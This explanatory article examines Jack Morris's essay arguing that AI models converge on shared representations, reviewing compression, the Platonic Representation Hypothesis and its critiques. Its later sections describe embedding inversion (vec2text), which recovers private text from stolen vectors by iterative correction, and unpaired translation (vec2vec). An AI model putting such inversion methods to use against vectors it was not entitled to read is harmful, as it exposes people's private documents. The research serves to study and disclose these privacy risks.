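# Jack Morris's Essay "All AI Models Might Be The Same"

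## What does the essay argue?

In July 2025 the machine-learning researcher Jack Morris published an essay, *All AI Models Might Be The Same*, on his blog, Token for Token. He argues that AI models from different teams, with different designs, organise what they learn in such similar ways that a program can translate one model's internal representations into another's without a dictionary. He thinks this happens because the models all learn about the same world, and there is roughly one good way to summarise it. He ends by speculating that the same kind of translation might some day work on the speech of whales or on scripts that nobody can read.

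Morris, who publishes as John X. Morris, completed a doctorate at Cornell University in 2025 and worked as a student researcher at Meta during it, according to AI Engineer's profile *Jack Morris*. In summer 2025, the Latent Space podcast episode *Information Theory for Language Models* introduced him as known for studying language models through information theory, the mathematics of how many bits a message needs. He has since cofounded Engram, a company working on long-term memory for AI models, which launched in June 2026 with $98 million in funding, according to Quartz (2026).

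Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, began discussing the essay within a day. Their thread, *All AI models might be the same* (2025), dates from 17 July and has 71 comments, including a reply from Morris under his GitHub username, jxmorris12. Much of the thread is about animals and whether language models think at all. A smaller number of comments, some of them good, criticize the essay's argument.

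### Representations and closeness

A neural network works on numbers, so a language model must first turn a word like "dog" into a list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer of the network then turns that list into another one. Any such list is a representation. An embedding is a representation that a model outputs after being trained to place inputs of similar meaning near each other. Search engines use embeddings to find documents on the same subject as a query, even if they share few words with it. Morris notes that a typical text embedding has around 1,000 numbers.

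The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The result runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In a toy model with two numbers per word, "dog" might be (3, 4), "wolf" (4, 3) and "bread" (−4, 3), each with length 5. For dog and wolf, the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For dog and bread, they add up to −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the two words are unrelated in this model.

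Researchers compare two models by looking at which inputs each one represents as similar. For example, one model might place "dog" nearer to "cat", while another with different training data or a different design places it nearer to "wolf" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The more closely these patterns match over many inputs, the higher the models' representational similarity.

With those terms in hand, Morris's argument runs as follows:

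1. People share a sense of which things are close in meaning, because they live in the same world and build similar mental models of it.
2. Language models learn by compressing data, since predicting the next word and compressing text are the same task.
3. When the data outgrow a model's storage, the model has to combine information from separate examples, and for a given design and size only one way of doing so compresses the data well.
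4. Different models therefore converge on one representation, as MIT researchers had proposed in *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024).
5. The success of vec2vec, a method Morris co-wrote for translating embeddings between models without matched examples, confirms the convergence.
6. If the shared structure extends far enough, a similar method might translate whale speech or Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete.

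### Mussolini or Bread

The evidence for the first step is a party game called "Mussolini or Bread", which Morris played with his friends when he was growing up. One player thinks of anything at all, and the other may ask only which of two things it is closer to. The game is named after its opening question, which asks whether the thing is closer to Mussolini or to bread.

In the sample round, the first answer is Mussolini. The second, after some hesitation, is Mussolini over the footballer David Beckham, and the guesser concludes that the target must be a person. Bill Clinton then beats Mussolini and Pelé. Grace Hopper, a pioneer of programming, beats Clinton, and Richard Hamming, who invented error-correcting codes, beats Hopper. The seventh question, Hamming or Claude Shannon, includes the target, which is Shannon, the founder of information theory.

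Players don't agree beforehand on what "closer" means, yet most newcomers can play on their first try. Morris suggests this may be because the world determines a single way in which things are related, and each player's brain has built nearly the same model of it.

Several readers in the Hacker News thread were unconvinced. One of them, streptomycin, pointed out that the two answers don't imply a person, since an animal that seems more like Mussolini than like Beckham would get the same ones. Morris replied "Whoops" and hoped readers could overlook a "minor logical error". The error is minor, because later questions would soon have shown if the answer was an animal, and nothing else in the essay depends on the inference.

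TheSaifurRahman made a more serious complaint, writing that the game breaks down against somebody who knows obscure people the other player has never heard of. Players need similar knowledge, as some arithmetic suggests. Before the guesser named Shannon, the round had produced six answers, each a choice between two options, which can separate at most 2⁶ = 64 cases. A guesser with a fixed plan of questions could therefore arrive at no more than 64 different names on the seventh question. Since there are more than 64 things to choose from, the guesser must already have had a good idea of which names this friend was likely to pick. That knowledge comes from shared company and schooling as much as from the structure of reality. Another reader, npinsker, had played the game occasionally and could not remember ever completing a round when the target was a person.

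The reader somethingsome objected that closeness is not transitive, since A can be close to B, and B to C, without A being close to C. For example, Clinton is close to Mussolini as a head of government and to a jazz musician as a saxophonist, but Mussolini and the jazz musician have little in common. The lack of transitivity is not itself a problem, because nearness on an ordinary map is not transitive either, and maps are consistent. The problem is that the example switches from comparing people by political office to comparing them by the instrument they play. If people change the basis of comparison from one question to the next, there are many kinds of closeness, and success at the game shows only that players tend to guess which kind the other has in mind.

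Somebody also tried the game on ChatGPT, which kept asking about varieties of baked goods but did much better after a fuller explanation of the rules. This shows how a chatbot handles an unfamiliar game, and it leaves open whether the vectors inside the model match a human sense of closeness. Even if people always won the game, that would also be weak evidence about AI, because people have the same kind of brain as each other and friends share a good deal of culture. The game illustrates well what Morris means by a shared semantics, but the argument about machines has to start with compression.

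### Prediction as compression

Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 also supplies this step, by linking prediction to storage. If a sender and a receiver have the same predictive model, the best possible code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a word to which the model gives probability *p*. A word with probability 1/2 therefore takes 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/16 takes 4. The total for a text is the sum over its words, so three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 take 6 bits. With a poorer model that gave each of them a probability of 1/16, they would take 12.

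*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, shows how to build such a code with arithmetic coding. Its example is the four-letter string AIXI. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives every possible letter a slice as wide as its probability. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the slice from 0 to 0.45. Within that slice, I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36, which is 60% of the width, because the model gives I a probability of 0.6 after an A. After two more letters, the encoder writes a binary number that identifies the remaining slice. That number is 0101010, which takes seven bits, where plain text storage would use 32. A more likely string needs fewer digits because it leaves a wider slice. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the letters.

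The average of these code lengths over a text is the log loss, which developers minimise when they train a language model. So training a model to predict text is literally training it to compress text, which is the second step of the argument. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) likewise concludes that a lower loss on a text means fewer bits are needed to store it without error.

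Delétang and colleagues then measured how well real models compress data. They used Chinchilla, a family of language models trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. For comparison, they also tested standard compression programs and very small Transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) that they had trained on Wikipedia alone.

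| Compressed size as % of original | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 (general-purpose program) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (image format) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (audio format) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 800,000 parameters | 21.7 | 185.1 | 131.1 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
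| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The larger Chinchilla does better in every column, which is the finding Morris cites, and it beats PNG on images and FLAC on sound despite its diet of text. (The paper's abstract gives it even lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

Morris leaves out that the receiver also needs a copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and when Delétang and colleagues included the model's size, their "compressed" gigabyte of Wikipedia came to 140 times its original size. Once its own size is counted, a large model saves space only if it has a great deal of data to compress, which in practice it does. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens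 (words or pieces of words), or roughly 7 terabytes.

That paper is also the source of the third step. To measure how much a model can store, Morris and his co-authors trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on data with no patterns to generalise from. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 options carries exactly 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. If the trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, the difference must come from having stored that sequence. The sum of these differences over all the training sequences is the amount the model has memorised.

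The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorised rose until it reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds because training may not find the best possible settings. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found about 2 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4. If 3.6 holds for much larger models, the 8-billion-parameter model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of its training text.

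The researchers then trained models on real text, using 64-token pieces of web pages with duplicates carefully removed. A model can predict some of this text from general patterns without memorising it, so they compared each model with a stronger reference model that had seen far more text. When the smaller model encodes a training example in fewer bits than the reference model, they count the difference as memorisation. As long as the dataset fits into the model's capacity, the model memorises, and its predictions on unseen text get worse as the dataset approaches that limit. Beyond the limit, memorisation declines and the predictions on unseen text improve quickly. For these models, the change came at roughly 100,000 examples, depending on model size.

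### Is there only one good compression?

Morris thinks that at this turning point a model can no longer keep its examples separate and has to combine them. He states this as fact in the essay, but in the paper he and his co-authors introduce it with "one theory is". He also uses "compression" in two senses in the essay. He writes that models generalise by learning to compress, but in a caption below that text he writes that generalisation starts when compression "is no longer possible". He must mean storing examples one at a time in the caption and finding what they have in common in the text.

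This account may well be right about why models generalise, but it doesn't show that they all generalise in the same way. A model short of space could save some by treating dolphins as a variety of shark, which helps it predict sentences about swimming, or as a variety of cow, which helps with sentences about nursing young. More data would narrow the options, since a model that has to predict both kinds of sentence needs both groupings. This is the best reason to expect some convergence. The memorisation experiments could not show how far the options narrow, because they measured bits and losses, and two models can have the same totals while arranging their contents quite differently.

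In the table above, for example, LZMA2 and the smaller Transformer shrink Wikipedia to nearly the same size, 23.0% and 21.7%. LZMA2 finds repeated strings of characters, while the Transformer predicts each character from those before it. The larger of the two small Transformers compresses Wikipedia better than any of the standard programs but more than doubles the size of images, so a compressor's performance on one kind of data is little help in predicting its performance on another.

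Morris can answer that these are different sorts of machine, and his wording does exclude them. He writes that there is only one good compression of the data "under a given architecture and within a fixed number of parameters." But this restriction seriously weakens his argument, because the title refers to all AI models and the rest of the essay concerns models that differ in both architecture and size. A claim about models of one design and one size cannot explain why models of several designs and sizes should agree. Readers could also easily miss the qualification. One set of notes on *All AI Models Might Be The Same* (2025), from 18 July, reduces the thesis to the claim that there is only one correct way to compress things.

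Morris later gives a second reason for convergence. He suggests that there is one true model of the world, and that an infinitely large model with infinite training data might simulate it perfectly. This is in tension with his first reason, the compression argument, in which models agree because their space is limited. By Morris's own measurements, a model with space to spare memorises its examples and generalises badly. The two reasons are compatible only if data keep growing faster than storage, a condition Morris does not discuss.

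Theoretical work on a simpler kind of network suggests that Morris may be wrong to infer convergence from compression, even where models do converge. Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* studies deep linear networks, which lack the non-linear operations that give real models most of their power. It shows that two such networks of different width and depth, trained on different data by stochastic gradient descent (the standard method, which adjusts the parameters in small steps on random samples), end up with the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation. This is convergence across architectures, which goes further than Morris's restricted claim. Yet most of the solutions that minimise the loss in these networks do not match in this way, and the training method happens to find ones that do. If anything similar holds for large language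 models, they may resemble each other because people train them alike, not because there is only one good way to compress the data.

The reader somethingsome raised a related doubt on Hacker News with two thought experiments. In the first, someone permutes the meanings of all the words in a language, and somethingsome doubts that a network trained on the result would compress it in a similar way. Morris's argument is stronger here. If every "dog" becomes "bread" and so on, the statistics of the text stay the same apart from the labels, and a network that treats words as arbitrary symbols should learn the same pattern with the labels exchanged. The second experiment is a stronger objection. If someone inserts an increasing sequence of words between the words of an ordinary text, a reader can still recover the meaning, but the network must also keep track of the sequence. What a model must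 represent therefore depends on how people write as well as on the world they write about.

### The same up to what?

Two models almost never contain the same numbers, so "the same" needs a definition. Rotating the toy model's space by 90 degrees sends each vector (x, y) to (−y, x). "Dog" moves from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), "wolf" from (4, 3) to (−3, 4) and "bread" from (−4, 3) to (−3, −4). Every number changes, but the similarity of dog and wolf is still 24/25, and that of dog and bread is still 0. Anyone who compared the raw numbers of the original and rotated models would wrongly conclude that "dog" in the second means "bread" in the first, because both have the vector (−4, 3).

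The same holds in any number of dimensions. A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, so (Ru)·(Rv) equals u·v for any two vectors u and v, and the rotation preserves all lengths and angles. Training doesn't favor any orientation as long as the later layers can rotate along with the earlier ones. In a separate discussion reproduced on Hacker Q&A, a reader called mikewarot made a similar point about weights. He wrote that even if two models from different random starting points converged completely, the order of their dimensions would be random, and someone would have to rearrange one model to match the other. Reordering the dimensions also preserves all lengths and angles.

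So the thesis can only be that models are the same up to some transformation, and its strength depends on which transformations are allowed. Rotating the space or reordering its dimensions preserves all distances and cosines between vectors. Stretching the space evenly changes the distances but preserves the cosines. Stretching it in only one direction changes the cosines too, so two words that were close together can end up far apart. If any transformation is allowed, the thesis is empty, because some function maps any finite set of distinct vectors onto any other set of the same size. Morris never says which transformations he would allow. He writes that different models are learning the same thing "in some sense".

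## Are AI models converging on one representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2024) are more definite than Morris about what the models share. Their hypothesis, which Morris's fourth step relies on, is that neural networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality" in how they represent their inputs. An objective is whatever the training rewards, such as predicting the next word, and a modality is a kind of data, such as text or images.

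This combines two claims, that models are growing more alike and that they are converging on a description of the world. The first could be true without the second if the models were all learning the same quirks of their training data.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows that things outside cast on the wall. In the hypothesis, the shadows are training data. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it are two shadows of the same animal, and a model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on sentences may both infer the animal from them. As Quanta Magazine explains, Huh and colleagues put the ordinary world outside the cave, where Plato had put ideal forms.

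They also work out one candidate for the "statistical model", in an idealised world of separate events. A network in this world learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. When it does this as well as possible, the product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

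Suppose red and orange each make up a tenth of all observations. By chance, they would appear together in 1 pair out of 100. If they actually appear together in 4 out of 100, the value is the log of the ratio, log 4, or about 1.4. Two colours that appear together as often as chance predicts get log 1 = 0. The formula doesn't depend on whether the observations are pixels or words. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the probabilities are the same for both, so a vision model and a language model must learn the same similarities. On real data, Huh and colleagues found that colours have roughly the same layout in language models, in co-occurrence counts from small photographs and in human perception.

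### Why models might converge, and where they might not

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence outside the idealised world. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Any representation good enough for ten tasks is good enough for the first five, so adding tasks can only rule out candidates. This is close to a truism, and more than one representation may remain.

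Another reason for convergence is that if a best representation exists, a model with more capacity is more likely to reach it, whereas two small models may stop at different approximations. But a large model can also fit the same data in more ways, so the paper adds that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly as models grow. This explanation is closer to Morris's remark about an infinitely large model than to his compression argument, which depends on storage being limited.

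"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges several limits to its argument. A caption can't convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", so text and image models can match only as far as their data contain the same information. Robotics has shown less convergence so far. A system with one narrow job, such as predicting protein structures, may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality. Researchers also often try to make AI resemble human thinking and use similar hardware, which could make their models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

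### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can also measure representational similarity between a text model and a vision model. Huh and colleagues give an example on their project page. If the two models match, the words "apple" and "orange" should be about as similar in the text model as pictures of an apple and an orange are in the vision model.

The score measures how many nearest neighbours two models share. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are wolf, cat and fox in one model, and cat, wolf and horse in another. The lists share two of their three entries, so the score for "dog" is 2/3. The order within each list doesn't matter. The score for the pair of models is the average over all inputs, and it reaches 1 only if every input has the same neighbours in both.

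This measure covers only each item's nearest few neighbours. Huh and colleagues first tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities at once, and found only a very weak trend. They defend the switch by saying that the precise similarity of an orange and Bill Gates may not be critical. But "Mussolini or Bread" depends on such similarities, because its opening question compares two things that are usually both far from the target. So the main evidence for Morris's fourth step largely leaves out the kind of closeness his essay begins with.

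### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues first used this measure to compare 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more of 19 visual tasks resembled each other more. These models had all learned from images, so the team then ran a harder test on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model, and counted how many matched. They did this for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

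Quanta Magazine reports that the test used five vision models and 11 language models. But the five are types of vision model, most of them in several sizes. A later team that repeated the test had 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Huh and colleagues measured prediction in bits per byte, which is a measure of compression, so the test also supports Morris's link between compressing text well and converging. However, this evidence is only a correlation, and the models differ in many other ways.

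The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means an item's two lists of ten neighbours had 1.6 entries in common on average. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 entries, so the match is about 16 times better than chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

Morris also cites interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a network do. The Circuits articles of 2020 reported that separately trained image networks contain similar units, such as ones that respond to curves at a particular angle. Universal Sparse Autoencoders, a 2025 paper, describes a tool trained on several vision models at once. The tool rewrites a model's vectors as combinations of a few features, many of them recognisable to people, and features found in one model can be used to rebuild the vectors of another.

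These findings make it hard to believe that each network learns a completely different set of features, but they don't show how much of a network the shared features cover. A tool whose training rewards common features will find some. The networks were also all image models, so the results are little evidence about text. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) also notes that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only some of their features, so a list of features depends partly on the tool that produced it.

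### Larger models score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies a flaw in the usual way of comparing models of different sizes. Two sets of unrelated random vectors get a CKA score above zero, and the score rises with the number of entries per vector. The Wikipedia test used only 1,024 captions, while the widest models had about 8,000 entries per vector. Keeping only the best score across all pairs of layers also gives deeper models more chances of a lucky match, because two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

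Their correction is a permutation test:

1. Compute the score for the correctly matched pictures and captions, keeping the highest over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture goes with a random one, and use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Compute the highest score again. Whatever similarity remains is due to chance.
4. Repeat this many times and sort all the scores, including the real one. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and the 191st from the bottom is the threshold. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
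5. If the real score is no higher than the threshold, set it to 0. Otherwise subtract the threshold and rescale so that a perfect match still gets 1. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the 204 pairs. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that measure depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width of the model.

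They conclude that models are increasingly similar in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between even those neighbours. Two maps could similarly put every town next to the right towns but show the country with different shapes. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, but it is a considerably weaker claim.

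### Do pictures and captions carry the same information?

Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley who has advised three of the four MIT authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while most of what we encounter in the world doesn't translate so easily. He pointed out that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the hypothesis, argues in the same article that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals" and that differences between models explain less than what they have in common. This is a good reason to look for shared structure, but the hypothesis also predicts that the differences will shrink, so they are also evidence about whether it is right.

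Efros and others have since tested the objection in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). They argue that with only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, a vision model matches a picture of a car to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches the picture's caption to one about the same make of car. When the team enlarged the set to 15 million items, the ten-neighbour overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. On the enlarged sets, the overlap between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models was still between 0.35 and 0.62.

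The overlap held steady when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours with the size of the set, keeping it at 1% of all items. So vision and language models agree on broad categories but mostly differ within them. Longer captions improved the match, as Huh and colleagues had predicted. But in a separate test on 12 language models, the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, with the match still well below that between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions can therefore explain only part of the gap.

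The upward trend also looks weaker than it did in 2024. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, similarity to the vision model levelled off among the newer models, though the trend partly continued when they used measures closer to next-word prediction.

### How much can neighbour overlap show?

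Shi and colleagues think these teams disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. They arrange the possible tests in a lattice, an ordering in which one test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Having the same neighbours is near the bottom, having all distances in the same order is higher, and having the same distances is at the top. For example, if the distances between three items are 3, 4 and 5 in one model and 3, 5 and 7 in another, the order and the neighbours are the same, but the geometry is not. The Platonic hypothesis, in its idealised form, is that models have the same distances, but its main evidence comes from tests near the bottom of the lattice.

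Shi and colleagues also argue that the correction by Gröger and colleagues may have removed a real trend. When the correction is applied to the highest score across layers, its threshold tends to follow the layer with the highest chance score, and that chance score can rise faster than the real one as models grow. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three sizes. In the Pythia family, it barely changed the correlation (0.93 to 0.89). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. Global convergence is therefore an open question again.

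However, Shi and colleagues also found that the trend can reverse with a detail of data preparation, which makes it weak support for a claim about reality. Huh and colleagues trim unusually large entries from the vectors before comparing them. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of one model family, BLOOMZ, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92.

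They also argue, against Koepke and colleagues, that finding the same ten neighbours among millions is a stricter test than finding them among a thousand, so some decline is to be expected. That is correct, but pairs of models of the same modality did far better on the stricter test. The difference matters for Morris because his experiments translate between text models, which could have a great deal in common even if a language model and a vision model share only broad structure.

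### A theorem and its premises

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun proved convergence for one class of models, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of the same scene. One term in its training objective rewards it for giving both inputs nearly the same vector, and a second term stops it from giving every input the same vector.

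The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which every picture or text identifies its state completely. The pairs must link the same states equally often in each modality, each model must reach the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique up to rotation. Under these conditions, separately trained models of images, text or anything else learn the same representation, up to a rotation. This is because describing the states in words instead of pixels only relabels them, so both models are solving the same problem.

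Balestriero and LeCun also trained a small text JEPA on descriptions of 940 million web images, pairing different descriptions of the same image. On the Wikipedia test it scored 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 660 times as many parameters. Both scores mean fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. In a related comparison, next-word prediction needed 42 times as many training samples to reach the same similarity to a vision model. How closely a text model resembles a vision model depends heavily on how it is trained.

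Li (2026) replied in November in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, arguing that if both members of a pair always show the same state, the solution is almost never unique, so there is nothing for the theorem to apply to. Li does not say that the theorem is false. For example, a model might give each of three equally common scenes a single number, with mean 0 and variance 1. One model could assign 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both are perfect solutions because two photographs of one scene always get the same number. Yet the first model puts scenes one and two as far apart as possible, while the second gives them the same number.

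The theorem avoids this problem if the pairs also link different but related states, as its general wording allows, because training then favors placing some scenes closer together than others. But the experiments still fall outside the theorem, as Li points out, because a caption shows only part of a picture. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this limit. Their proof also does not cover ordinary language models. For next-word prediction, their analysis determines the representation at best up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch the space in one direction.

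### Similar answers from different representations

Such a stretch doesn't have to change what a model does. In the toy model, "dog" is (3, 4) and "bread" is (−4, 3), with a similarity of 0. Multiplying every first entry by 10 gives (30, 4) and (−40, 3), with a similarity of about −0.98. If the next layer divides its weights for that entry by 10, every output stays the same.

Shi and colleagues tested how often this freedom matters in practice. They trained pairs of simple linear networks on the same task from different random starting points. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any training-set size passed their tests for matching neighbours or distances. With weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights, the networks matched reliably when trained on about 4,000 examples or more. When they trained realistic image networks on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs had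 closely matching neighbours even without weight decay.

The reverse can happen too, since two models with identical vectors will give opposite answers if their final layers have opposite weights. Similar answers from rival chatbots therefore show that they behave alike, but checking whether Morris is right requires comparing their vectors.

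## What did Morris's work on embeddings show?

The experiments behind the fifth step of the essay grew out of a privacy problem. Many companies store embeddings of their documents in a vector database so that an AI system can find relevant documents before answering a question. Some keep the text themselves and send only the vectors to an outside hosting service. This seems safe because the vectors look like random numbers. Morris spent about a year of his PhD on embedding inversion, which means recovering the original text from its embedding.

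### Recovering a sentence from its vector

Morris expected inversion to work because an embedding has plenty of room for a sentence. He says a typical embedding takes up 16 kilobytes, though its 1,000 or so numbers, at the usual 32 bits each, take up only 4 kilobytes. His earlier article in The Gradient, *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* (2024), gives the example of 768 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes, for a text of around 25 words, which would need roughly 150 bytes as plain text. Other researchers had also rebuilt photographs from only the 1,000 class probabilities that an image classifier outputs.

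It turned out to be hard, because texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, first trained a model to write the text directly from the vector. The embeddings of its guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the target, but the exact-match rate was zero. Their solution, vec2text, corrects the guess repeatedly:

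1. One model turns the target embedding into a first guess at the text.
2. The embedding model under attack turns that guess into a vector.
3. A second model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a new guess.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times. In the most thorough version it follows several guesses at once and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

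In one example, the hidden sentence is about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess describes an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, with a similarity of 0.85. The second has the right year and profession but the wrong day and town. The third lacks only a comma, and the fourth matches the sentence exactly.

Morris writes in the essay that this method recovered text "at the level of a long sentence with 94% exact accuracy." The 2023 paper gives 92.0%, for Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens (about 25 words) and an embedding model called GTR. The higher figure is also plausible, since Seputis, Li and colleagues got 94.0% when they reran the released inverter for *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). Both figures depend on favourable conditions. When the method followed only one guess at a time, the rate fell to 40.6%.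 With an OpenAI embedding model, the full method recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts and only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens.

The inverter also works for only one embedding model, because it learns what the directions in that model's space mean, and the same directions may mean something else in another model's space. Training it takes millions of embeddings, and each correction requires another query to the model. These requirements are still a practical obstacle. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained separate inverters for three models, and the one for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took more than 60 hours on five GPUs. With at most five corrections, it recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

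Morris reasoned that if all models learn the same thing, one inverter should work for all of them, as long as a program can first translate the vectors. But someone who steals vectors from an unknown model has no paired data for learning the translation.

### Matching shapes without a dictionary

A triangle shows why translation might be possible anyway. Suppose that A and B are 3 apart, B and C are 4 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. Someone rotates a copy of the triangle and renames the corners, so that P and Q are 5 apart, Q and R are 3 apart, and P and R are 4 apart. The distances are enough to match the new names to the old ones. B is the corner where the sides of length 3 and 4 meet, so it must be R. By the same reasoning, A is Q and C is P.

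This fails with an equilateral triangle because all six ways of matching the corners fit equally well. Unpaired translation therefore works only if the two models arrange their inputs in nearly the same shape, and that shape is irregular enough to fit in only one way.

Embeddings are harder to match because the stolen vectors and the attacker's own come from different texts, so no vector in one set has an exact match in the other. But the embeddings of two large samples of similar text should form the same dense regions, such as a big one for sport and a smaller one for chemistry, with similar distances between them. The attacker can use these regions in place of the corners.

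This also makes unpaired translation a better test of Morris's thesis than paired translation. A program without pairs can use only the shapes of the two spaces, whereas a flexible program with enough pairs could learn to convert between spaces whose shapes have little in common.

### How vec2vec translates

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec. Morris was the last of the paper's four authors. The central idea of vec2vec comes from CycleGAN, a 2017 method that can turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras without training on matched pairs.

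For each embedding model, vec2vec has an input adapter (A₁ or A₂), a small network that converts the model's vectors into a shared latent space, which is the translator's own internal format. A network T, common to both models, processes the result. An output adapter (B₁ or B₂) then converts it into the format of either model. For a vector x from model 1, the translation into model 2 is

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

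and the route back into its own space is R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))). F₂ and R₂ do the same for vectors from model 2. Training combines four goals:

1. Adversarial loss: a separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Further discriminators do this in the latent space.
2. Reconstruction: a vector sent into the latent space and back should return unchanged, so training reduces ‖R₁(x) − x‖².
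3. Cycle consistency: a vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged, so training reduces ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
4. Vector space preservation: two vectors should be as similar after translation as before, so F₁(x)·F₁(x′) should stay close to x·x′.

The adversarial loss alone would allow a translation that puts passages about dogs where passages about bread belong, as long as the whole collection looked right. Cycle consistency would allow it too, if translating back reversed the mistake. Preserving similarities rules out this mistake, because "dog" is close to "wolf" and "bread" is not. When Jha and colleagues removed the preservation term from one translator, its top-1 accuracy (the share of translated vectors whose nearest neighbour is the correct one) fell from 0.91 to 0.00. Removing cycle consistency or the latent discriminators had the same effect.

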